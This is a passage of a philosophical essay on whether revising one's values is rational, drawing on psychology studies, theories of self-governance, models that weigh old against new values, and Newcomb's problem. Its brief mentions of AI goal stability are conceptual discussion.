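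The direction of the errors is more informative, since random variation in people's moods should roughly cancel out. The students expected 0.22 standard deviations more improvement than occurred, mainly because few of them expected to get worse, not because they assumed they would stay the same.

The same distinction explains a dispute about life satisfaction, which researchers have measured in the same people for decades, though it is not a value. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson found in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) that Americans underestimated how much their satisfaction would change in either direction. Busseri and Harris replied in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020) that only 36 per cent of individuals had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. Both results are correct.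 On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person predicted a change of 0.82 points and experienced one of 0.97, and an average difference this small can occur even when most people do not underestimate.

Newer evidence about personality avoids the problems of faulty memories and passing moods. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought that personality traits changed less than nearly everything else, including health and self-esteem. Data from 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of the traits changed about as much as many of these other characteristics, and often more. However, the participants were judging people in general rather than themselves, and traits are not values. People probably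 do underestimate how much their values will change, but nobody has a good estimate of how far off they are.

### Changes that nobody chooses

People's values can change after they live through an earthquake, emigrate or have children. People often choose to emigrate or have children, but that does not mean they choose the new values. Even a trivial choice may change people's values as a side effect. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several objects, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. They tended to rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good, so they come to like it less.

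Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man would rate a blue mug 6 and a red one 4 if he were careful, but at first he carelessly rates both 5. He chooses the blue one, then rates them again more carefully and gives them 6 and 4. His ratings have moved two points apart, but the choice only revealed a preference he already had.

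One solution is to have some people rate the objects twice before they choose. Their ratings will also move apart, and since they haven't chosen yet, the choice can't be the cause. If the ratings move further apart in people who choose after the first rating and before the second, the difference is evidence of a real effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined studies that avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, had already found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, though the proof's conclusion still holds in some cases. They noted that the effect occurs even when people choose blind, so that their choices can't reveal what they like.

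The effect may not extend to decisions with money at stake. In a large experiment that used real payments and in effect randomised people's first choices, *Does choice change preferences?* found no sign that people later favoured the options they had chosen. Liking a mug slightly more is also a very small change, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether choosing a career could change what someone most values.

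People can also lose track of moral opinions they have just expressed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When the participants discussed the survey afterwards, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said.

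The experiment tested attitudes to particular statements, and some participants may have had no firm opinion to begin with. People can also argue for a view for a minute without adopting it. But the experiment makes it less plausible that people closely supervise changes in their values. Someone may want their values to change only through careful reflection, but they can't ensure this if they don't notice some of the changes.

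### Whether people want to change

Before their main study, Molouki and colleagues asked 100 people how pleased they would be if each of their personality traits and values increased or decreased. For every one of the ten values except conformity, people said on average that they would be pleased by an increase and displeased by a decrease. This suggests that people have preferences about their own values, but few seem to want to exchange one value for another. Someone who came to care more about both achievement and pleasure might still make the same choice whenever the two conflicted.

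Most research on wanting to change oneself concerns personality. *Volitional Personality Change in Adolescence* (2026) states that most adults want to change some aspect of their personality. In two 16-week studies published in 2015, Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley found that people who wanted to become more extraverted, for example, tended to change somewhat in that direction. But a person's present values may be enough to explain such a wish. A shy man may want to be more outgoing because he already wants friends.

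People are warier of changing what they consider central to themselves. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported that healthy young people were much less willing to take a pill to improve a trait they saw as fundamental to the self, such as ease in company, than one to improve their memory. This difference disappeared when the pill was advertised as enabling people to be who they really were. The participants seem to have objected less to taking a pill than to becoming someone else. Their reluctance is stronger evidence of this than a refusal of the murder pill, because these pills were supposed to improve them.

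Jessie Sun and Goodwin found a similar pattern in 2020. They asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits. People were less interested in changing morally important traits, such as honesty and compassion, than traits such as anxiety and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin controlled for people's existing self-ratings, so people thinking they were already honest enough does not fully explain it. This may be because people judge a change in their compassion by how compassionate they are now. A woman who thinks she gives the right amount of weight to other people's needs may regard giving them more as a mistake.

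The success of the advertisements fits what psychologists have found about the "true self". In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, about 800 participants read about people who had changed, and were more likely to say the change revealed the person's true self when it was morally good than when it was bad. This may help explain why people who approve of their new values say they had held them all along.

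Researchers can deliberately change some of people's values. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv reported in 2014 that people valued benevolence more after an exercise in which they persuaded themselves that helping others is important, and that the effect lasted for weeks. Lake and colleagues suggest that benevolence may be easier to change than other values, because it does not become more stable as people consider it more important. But the participants in the 2014 study had not asked to become more benevolent, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

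### Evidence for a revision clause

To show that people have a revision clause, researchers would need to find them wanting a change in their values for its own sake, apart from its effects. Suppose a woman can either set up an annual payment of £500 to a food bank or take a free course that will make her care enough about hungry people to give the same amount. Nobody else will know which she chose, and she expects to be equally happy either way. If she prefers the course, she wants to care more about hungry people, and not only to get money to the food bank. None of these researchers offered people a choice like this.

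Without such a test, most of the evidence has a simpler explanation, which is that people judge everything by their present values. They welcome changes that would help them get what they already want, and resist changes to what matters most to them. They may also have a revision clause that favours becoming kinder or braver and opposes most other changes to the self. The evidence is compatible with a clause of that kind, but counts against one that favours revision in general.

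The fourth premise is therefore right that changes in values are normal, especially in young adults. Many of these changes are small, though, and people seem to foresee or choose few of them. Nor are the changes rational just because they are normal, since it is probably also normal to underestimate how much one will change, and that is a mistake. Quoidbach and colleagues found that it led people to offer too much for a ticket to see their current favourite band in ten years' time.

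## Rationality as self-alignment

The LessWrong reply concludes that revising one's values is rational if rationality means self-alignment, or agreement with oneself. The argument is presumably that people's evaluations sometimes favour changing those same evaluations, so someone who makes such a change is acting in agreement with themselves.

This doesn't specify whether the person's evaluation before or after the change has to favour it. Before taking the murder pill, Gandhi hates murder, intends never to commit it and approves of both attitudes. Afterwards he wants to murder people, plans to do it and is glad of both. He agrees with himself equally before and after, so whether he should take the pill depends on whether he has to agree with his earlier or his later self.

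### Coherence and self-government

The weaker version of the standard concerns a person's attitudes at a single time. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher John Broome treats rationality as a set of requirements on how attitudes combine. One requirement is that people who believe they ought to do something intend to do it. A woman who believes she ought to leave her job but does not intend to leave violates this requirement. She could satisfy it equally well by deciding to leave or by ceasing to believe that she ought to.

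Alex Worsnip, in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), distinguishes this kind of rationality from responding correctly to reasons. Roughly, he counts a set of attitudes as incoherent if anyone who had them all, and saw clearly that they did, would be disposed to give up at least one. The woman would probably feel pressure to do so once she admitted to herself what she believed. Gandhi would not feel it before or after taking the pill. A pill that made him want to kill people but left his disapproval of killing intact would make him less coherent than one that changed both.

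The stronger version requires people to govern themselves over time. According to Michael Bratman, people do this largely through plans and policies. For example, a father may adopt a policy of putting his children before his career and follow it for years. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman compares such a person to people acting together, because his earlier and later decisions support one another much as two singers do in a duet. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that people have to unify themselves by acting on principles they can go on accepting. If someone adopted a new principle with every impulse, she thinks, there would be only a series of impulses and no person directing them.

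The stronger version better explains what is wrong with the pill, which would destroy commitments that Gandhi has kept for most of his life. But it must allow some changes, or nobody could rationally lose their faith or leave a bad marriage. Bratman lets people abandon a plan when they have good reason to. Suppose the father is offered a demanding job abroad and expects that taking it would make him care more about his career. He has good reason to refuse according to his present values, but good reason to accept according to the values he would acquire.

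### Weighing old values against new ones

A person may side partly with each set of values. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people who choose their worldview, meaning the way they evaluate their experiences, as well as their acts. When such a person considers a future act, their current values get a weight of λ and the values they will have by then get a weight of 1 − λ. The score of a future act *x* is

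(1 − λ) × *u*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) + λ × *u*<sub>current</sub>(*x*).

Suppose a violinist can stay in her orchestra (act A) or enter a convent (act B). By her current values, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1. If she adopted a religious outlook, B would be worth 8 to her. Let λ be the weight on her current values and 1 − λ the weight on her future values. Keeping her values and doing A scores 5 for any λ, because her current and future values are the same. Switching and doing B scores 8(1 − λ) + λ, or 8 − 7λ. This is more than 5 when λ is below 3/7 (about 0.43), so in that case she should switch.

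| λ | Keeping her values and doing A | Switching and doing B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Switch |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.2 | Switch |
| 3/7 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3.8 | Keep |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Keep |

When λ is 1, she judges by her old values alone, like the realistic agent that keeps its utility function, and when λ is 0, she judges by her new values alone, like the hedonistic agent.

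The violinist can't adopt the religious outlook and then stay in the orchestra. Liu (2026) explains in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* that a person in this model chooses their next worldview but cannot bind their later selves, who make their own choices. So when the violinist chooses her values, she also chooses what she will do.

The result also depends on putting the two sets of values on one scale, which Liu calls a substantive assumption. As with the woman who reversed her ranking of three careers, an arbitrary change to the numbers for the new values can change the result. If we subtract 5 from every number in the violinist's religious outlook, switching scores 3 − 2λ, which is always less than 5.

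Bernheim and colleagues call the trait behind λ "mindset flexibility", and a more flexible person has a lower λ. Their model predicts what people with a given λ will do, but it doesn't determine which λ is rational. Some philosophers would set it at 1. Strohmaier and Messerli report Isaacs's view that people whose utilities may change should maximise expected utility by their current ones. One defence is that people acting on their current values often take their future ones into account already. A man who realises that he will want to retire and go fishing may start saving for it now. But he might instead despise the idler he expects to become and save less to thwart him. Strohmaier and Messerli think that current values alone cannot resolve such a conflict. Second-order desires don't resolve it either, because they may change too.

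If λ is between 0 and 1, a person's values can drift. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the violinist enters the convent. Some years later she could join a severe sect, which is worth 12 by the outlook it would give her, 3 by her religious outlook and −20 by her original values. Joining scores 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.4, compared with 8 for staying in the convent, so she joins. As a violinist she would have scored joining at 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × (−20) = −0.8 and refused.

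In an appendix to their paper, Bernheim and colleagues consider a naive person who wrongly expects each change of values to be the last. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a person cannot return to earlier values and must eventually stop changing, because each change has to raise how highly the person rates what they are doing. The violinist's rating, for example, rose from 5 to 8 to 12. The proof does not show that she would have wanted to end up with her final values.

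### Changes that people cannot imagine

The violinist knew in advance how much she would value life in the convent. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people facing the biggest choices in their lives often can't know how much they will value the outcome. Someone who has never had a child cannot imagine what having one will be like for them, and the experience may change what they care about most. They can't learn this from statistics about other parents, which are too coarse. Paul also thinks that an authentic choice normally requires imagining oneself in the outcome.

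Paul proposes choosing by what she calls revelatory value. People deciding whether to become parents should ask how much they want to discover what it is like and who they would become, instead of how good it would be. Strohmaier and Messerli object that someone can decide whether they want to find out without imagining the outcome. By Paul's own definition, the choice would then be inauthentic. Revelatory value also seems too indiscriminate, since the murder pill would reveal a great deal to Gandhi. Paul allows that people need not imagine plainly terrible outcomes, such as an amputation without anaesthetic, and Gandhi could call the pill one of these. But he would be judging it by his present values, and the problem was whether those should decide.

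Other philosophers think Paul exaggerates people's ignorance. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a proposal by Dougherty and colleagues that people can use testimony and similar experiences to estimate the value of an experience, even if they can't know how it will feel. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. This suggests transformative choices are not uniquely difficult, though people may also just be bad at predicting both. Predicting how happy one will be also differs from predicting what one will value.

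Sometimes the missing information can't change the decision. In an example based on work by Reuter and Messerli, a woman deciding whether to have a child gives 40 per cent of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what being a parent will feel like. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option. Without the unknown experience, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, the score for not having one would rise only to 0.425, which is still below 0.575.

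Chituc and colleagues replied that people may give the experience little weight because it is hard to evaluate, not because they think it unimportant. The weights might also change once the child arrives. Reuter and Messerli found that parents' weights were similar to those of people without children, which suggests that the weights don't change much on average. The woman's own weights could still change, since some parents' weights may have risen while others' fell.

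### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a kind of committee whose members are their past, present and future selves. The person should give each self a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted average of the selves' utilities. The person should use only their present beliefs, which already take account of what they have learned and expect to learn.

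Pettigrew's character Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She would now find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for independence. But she has read that police training tends to make people value conformity, so she expects to enjoy the work later. Suppose conservation is worth 6 to all of her selves, while police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to her future self. If *w* is the weight of her future self, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*. This is more than conservation's 6 when *w* is above 1/4. The calculation has the same form as the violinist's, with *w* in place of 1 − λ.

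If Aneri gave her past, present and future selves equal weight, police work would score higher, by about 7.3 to 6. Pettigrew rejects equal weights because of what he calls the Stoic objection. The same numbers could describe someone who lives under an oppressive government and can either work to improve it or learn to love it. Working to improve it is worth 6 to each of their selves, while learning to love it is worth 2 to their past and present selves and 18 to their future self. With equal weights, this person should learn to love oppression. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to one's present ones. On this view, a future self who becomes more enthusiastic about something one now detests will also count for less.

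Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) challenges Pettigrew's suggestion with two cases. In the first, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he expects that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's suggestion favours signing. In the second, Fernanda wants the portraits now but expects to prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, although her later values seem better. Pettigrew could add that morally better selves deserve more weight, but he holds that rationality itself places almost no constraint on the weights except that they add up to one. Burri therefore concludes that his theory gives people little practical guidance, though she doubts that any decision theory could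 do much better.

Pettigrew also describes cases in which a person cannot choose by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, by which the novel would have been good, and will wish she had written it. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about 40. A child conceived in three months would face no such risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. Yet she clearly ought to wait, and she can see this from her present values.

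### Growing into a value

People seldom change their values as suddenly as a pill would change them. Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that they often work toward a value they don't yet fully understand. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She finds the symphonies dull and has to promise herself chocolate to stay awake, but she senses that she is missing something. Callard says that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that she grasps only partly now and expects to grasp better later. Her later self, who understands the music, sets the standard that she is trying to meet.

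Callard argues that the student's existing wish to love music doesn't fully explain why she takes the class, because that wish is incomplete. The student can't yet say what is worth loving in a symphony, and if she only wanted to be the sort of person who likes symphonies, she would have no reason to keep listening for more. This seems a fair description of how people learn to love difficult things. It also fits the idea of self-government over time, because the student takes part in the change at every stage and can stop if it seems to be going wrong.

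But a recruit to a violent movement may go through the same stages as the student. At first he only dimly senses something noble about the cause. He attends meetings that bore him, and later he thinks he understands what he had glimpsed. If the student is rational and the recruit is not, the difference has to depend on whether music and violence really are worth valuing, and agreement with oneself doesn't establish that. Someone who thinks only self-alignment matters would have to accept that both are rational.

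### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit described the best-known example of a conflict between a person's earlier and later values in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent.

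Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thinks the wife may still refuse, because she can regard the middle-aged man as, in an important sense, someone other than the young man she promised. Pettigrew uses the case to support his view that people are less closely connected to selves who don't share their values.

Korsgaard objects that if the young man thinks there are good reasons to give the land away, he should regard them as reasons for his older self too. Instead, he predicts what his older self will do and takes precautions, as he might against a rival. On her view, he may get his way but he is not governing himself. A defender could say that it is sensible to guard against one's known weaknesses, like the patient who asked his wife to lock away his painkillers. But the patient expected a craving to overcome his judgment, while the nobleman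 may change his mind after thinking carefully.

*Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit supposed, and that living by his view might be far harder than he allowed. One difficulty is that if the middle-aged man is too different from the young one to cancel the promise, he could also say that he is too different to repay the young man's debts.

The wife's loyalty to the young man is also hard to separate from sympathy with his politics. Suppose a young landlord suspects that he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise to stop him from giving away the estate. He later becomes one, and begs her to let him feed the starving tenants. Few people would think she should refuse, although the two cases have the same structure. Like Burri's example of Fernanda, this suggests that people judge such conflicts partly by which values they think are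 better.

### Sour grapes and implanted values

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited. The λ calculation makes such preferences look very attractive. Suppose a man is stuck in a job worth 5 by his present values and could acquire values by which it would be worth 9. The change scores 9(1 − λ) + 5λ, or 9 − 4λ, which is more than 5 for every λ below 1. By this calculation, he should learn to like whatever he is stuck with if he gives his later values any weight.

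According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Elster held that an adaptive preference is not rational when an unintended causal process produces it, but can be when the person changes deliberately, which he called character planning. They note that Bruckner, by contrast, has defended the view that the unintended kind can be rational. Suppose an injury ends two dancers' careers. One sets out to find what is rewarding about teaching and comes to love it. The other begins to despise dancing without knowing why. Their new attitudes may be equally coherent, but the second dancer might stop despising dance if she realised she had started only because she could no longer do it.

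That suggests a stricter form of self-alignment, in which a person must still endorse a value after learning how they acquired it. The first dancer would pass this test easily. Many prejudices would fail it. For example, someone who learns that they distrust foreigners only because their parents did may begin to doubt that they should.

A thorough manipulator could defeat it. Alfred Mele imagined such a case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has many other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth and has brainwashers give her values like Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is glad to. If the dean told her what had happened, she might thank him.

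John Christman judges autonomy by whether the person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it at the time. Given her original values, Beth presumably would have resisted, but so would the religious woman who came to trust her own judgment over that of her church's elders. If every change that conflicts with the person's old values fails the test, then growing out of a strict upbringing fails along with brainwashing.

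The two processes do differ in other ways. At university the woman heard arguments on both sides, noticed her opinions changing, and could have gone back to the elders, whereas Beth had no chance to consider anything. A defender of self-alignment could therefore require that a change work through the person's ability to weigh reasons. This is probably the most plausible form of the standard, and it counts against the murder pill whatever Gandhi thinks of murder afterwards. But it requires more than agreement with oneself. It also counts against a depressed man's cure if the drug simply lifts his mood, unless he first weighed the reasons for taking it.

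### Whether incoherence is a reason to change

The problem so far has been that coherent people can have very different values. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has questioned whether the usual argument for coherence gives incoherent people a reason to change. That argument is that incoherent preferences can cost a person money for nothing, as they did the stamp collector who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Grace asked why this should bother the collector, who paid ten cents each time for a stamp she liked better. If the collector counts the loss of thirty cents against her preferences, Grace asked, why shouldn't she count the three improvements in their favour?

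Grace goes further, arguing that incoherent preferences can support becoming less coherent just as well as becoming more coherent. Suppose someone thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. They could swap $2 for an apple and then swap the apple for $1, and both swaps would seem fair. Their preferences therefore imply that $1 is as good as $2, and repeating the swaps can lead to almost any conclusion about what they want.

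In practice, people's inconsistencies don't spread like this. The stamp collector also wants to pay her rent, and her preference for thirty cents over nothing is not part of any cycle. Most of what she wants therefore gives her a reason to stop trading. She could stop without changing her taste in stamps, by refusing any series of exchanges that would bring her back to where she began. If she wants consistent tastes, she can reverse any one of her three preferences among the stamps. Her favourite would then be A, B or C, depending on which preference she reversed, and all three outcomes would be equally coherent.

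Pettigrew partly agrees with Grace. If the weights people give to their different selves change over time, someone could offer them a series of choices that leaves them worse off at every point than another series they could have chosen. He argues that being exploitable in this way does not show that they are irrational. Broome believes that people have reason to satisfy the requirements of rationality but admits that he cannot prove it. An agent whose preferences were incoherent throughout might therefore have no reason of its own to change, though probably no person is like that.

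### Reflection from different starting points

Reflection may not be a good guide, because the model with λ shows how careful people could end up in different places. Suppose two brothers are each torn between art and business. A wholly artistic outlook gives a career in art 1 and one in business 0, and a wholly commercial outlook does the reverse. The elder brother's present outlook is 51 per cent artistic and the younger's is 49 per cent. If λ is 0.5, becoming wholly artistic and choosing art scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.755 for the elder, while becoming wholly commercial and choosing business scores 0.745. The younger brother's scores are reversed. Bernheim and colleagues prove that people like these will move to opposite extremes and stay there, and each brother will then be sure he chose well.

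Liu found that a compromise can also last. Suppose both outlooks rate a third career, design, at 0, and each now rates the other's favourite career at −3. Someone split evenly between the two outlooks rates art at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. Becoming a wholehearted artist therefore scores (1 − λ) − λ, or 1 − 2λ, which is less than design's 0 when λ is above 0.5. At a λ of 0.6, both brothers would stay in design indefinitely, but someone who began as a wholehearted artist would remain one. This example refutes a conjecture by Bernheim and colleagues that inflexible people would always end up with a single pure outlook.

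These results are about a model, but human reflection may also depend on its starting point. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that people construct preferences from their memories, identity and social context, so different early experiences can lead to entirely different but equally consistent preferences. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, mentions several adults who trace their philosophy of life to a thought they had on a particular day when they were five, six or seven. They don't think they would necessarily have had the same thought later. This evidence is anecdotal, and people may exaggerate the importance of moments they remember.

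It is not always a problem if someone could easily have ended up with other values. A man can love his wife wholeheartedly while knowing that he would never have met her if he had caught an earlier train, and the elder brother can accept that he might have been just as happy in business. It is more worrying when the values concern how to treat other people. Suppose someone who opposes slavery learns that, with a different childhood, they would have reflected just as carefully and defended it. They will want to say that this other version of themselves would have been wrong, but self-alignment gives them no way to say so, because that version would have been just as self-aligned.

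### Petersen on coherence and final goals

The same companion to the book describes an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Like the paperclip AI, it would approve of its own goal on reflection. It might correct its mistakes about physics, because those would get in the way of baking, but it would have no similar reason to see the goal itself as a mistake.

In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen argued that coherence may constrain an agent's final goals. Nobody can fully specify a complex goal such as human happiness in advance, so a superintelligent AI would have to work out what the goal amounts to. It would do this by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it aims at, including its past and future aims. Petersen added that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. An AI that sought coherence between its own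 earlier and later goals might therefore also seek coherence with other agents' goals, and its reasoning would then be ethical.

The first part of the argument is plausible for complicated goals. People do something similar when they work out what honesty requires in a case they had not considered. But it wouldn't apply to an AI with a simple goal, and the cheesecake AI's goal is perfectly coherent over time. An agent that never changes its final goal has an easier time cooperating with its later selves than one that does. Coherence over time can rule out goals that keep undermining one another, but it still allows many others, including terrible ones.

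The step from one's own later selves to other agents is weaker. A general can take the enemy's goals into account in every decision without sharing any of them. Even if the boundary between agents is blurred, it doesn't follow that an agent must care about everyone. Suppose a woman saving for retirement becomes convinced that her connection to her future self is not much closer than her connection to her neighbour. She might start to care more about her neighbour, as Petersen would hope, but she might also stop saving, which would be no less coherent.

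## Rationality as winning

The five-step reply ends by doubting that a change of values is a winning move. Readers of LessWrong would have recognised the word "winning" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum. He had written in 2008 that rational agents should win, and he explained the slogan in *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009). He meant that if people who reason in a supposedly irrational way predictably get better results than you, you should reconsider what you call rational instead of consoling yourself with how well you reasoned. He did not mean that rational people always succeed, or that the world owes them success.

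The word "systematized" excludes luck. A man who spends his rent on lottery tickets and hits the jackpot has won, but most people who do the same lose their money. Several commenters preferred to say that rational agents maximise expected utility, which few decision theorists would dispute. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, another post on the forum, calls the shorter slogan "rationality is winning" a bit of a trap.

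The slogan becomes controversial when the best results go to people who will later do something that looks foolish. A change of values can make someone such a person.

### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky was thinking of a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and flies away. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has been right about all 100 people so far.

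| Your choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever Omega predicted, because nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Yet everyone who took only the opaque box has left with $1 million, while everyone who took both has left with $1,000.

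A much worse predictor would produce the same conflict. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take one box average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. People who take both average 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Causal decision theorists think people should choose the act with the best expected effects, so they recommend taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only one, because they think people should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

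### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box ask those who take both, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that people like him never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose.

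Lewis then asked whether his opponents had to accept this answer. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people who make whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. If either choice were irrational, the million would go to people who made it, which would make it rational. If neither were irrational, nobody would get the million, so taking both boxes would be better by $1,000 and taking one would be irrational. Since the story contradicts itself, evidential decision theorists can deny that anyone could predictably reward irrationality in this way, and Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

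A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post proposed a similar predictor as a counterexample to the slogan. This one puts a million in the box only if you are irrational. Lewis's reasoning suggests that this predictor is also impossible if "rational" just means choosing whatever can be expected to win.

Yudkowsky rejected the charge that Omega favours irrational people, arguing that Omega cares only about what people choose, not how they reason. The philosopher James Joyce had imagined Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type who refuses, but maintains that she was right to take the money given who she is. Yudkowsky replied that Rachel envies Irene only for a choice that Rachel could have made herself.

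*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (Wells, 2019) compares Irene to someone with blue eyes. If an observer puts the million in the opaque box only for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to take only one box, they will end up richer than green-eyed people who take both. But they will be richer because of their eyes, and they would have done better still by taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no different if the predictor works from a brain scan. The comparison seems right about causes, since choosing one box changes neither your eyes nor yesterday's scan. But a green-eyed person who takes one box will usually find it empty, whereas someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem will usually find a million. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters, and comparing how much money people end up with can't settle the disagreement.

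Wells also describes a game in which everybody has the same opportunities and evidential decision theorists do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for nothing or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A light gives some information about both the coin and a prediction of your choice, and you can look at it or pay $2,000 not to. Once you have looked, paying for the box is better news than taking it for nothing, whether the light is on or off, so an evidential decision theorist who looked would pay. Foreseeing this, they pay $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for nothing. They lose $1,000 on average, while a causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average.

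Followers of causal decision theory also lose money in some cases. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two in which they do so voluntarily. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories there are cases in which each does better than the other. In a game he devised, evidential decision theorists average 42 units and followers of one causal theory average 127. Lowering one payoff from 400 to below 60 reverses the result, even though that payoff doesn't affect the only decision on which the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that comparing riches tests which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. Adam Bales likewise argues in *Richness and rationality* that comparing riches does not resolve the dispute.

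The newest answer is that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that people should take both boxes in realistic set-ups where a predictor uses statistical patterns to do somewhat better than chance. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Even causal decision theory then recommends taking only one box, because you might be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box.

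### Choosing before the prediction

Yudkowsky points out that causal decision theorists partly agree with him. They think someone who can commit to taking one box before Omega examines them should do so, because the commitment causes Omega to fill the box.

Suppose a woman who wants only money learns that Omega will examine her tomorrow. Tonight she can take a pill that will give her such a horror of transparent boxes that she would give up far more than $1,000 to avoid touching one. If she takes it, Omega will notice the horror and put the million in the opaque box, and she will take only that box. She will end up with $999,000 more than if she had kept her old values and taken both boxes, so changing her values wins whichever choice is rational in Newcomb's problem.

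Both sides could agree that the pill was a good investment, but they disagree again when she acts on her new values. In another version of the puzzle, both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), holds that the rational choice is still to take both, though people who do so mostly find only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom he criticises, judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and so approve of leaving the $1,000 behind.

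### Winning by a fixed measure

Taking the pill counts as winning because we measured the result in dollars, which the woman wanted when she took it. Whether other changes to one's values count as winning depends just as much on what we measure.

A novelist wants to win a major prize and has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. If she came to want only to write a page a day, she would get what she wanted on 99 days out of 100. She would be winning by her new values but losing by her old ones, because she would stop revising and her small chance of the prize would shrink further. Anyone could win by their new values if they came to want whatever they were going to get anyway, as hedonistic agents do when they award themselves perfect scores.

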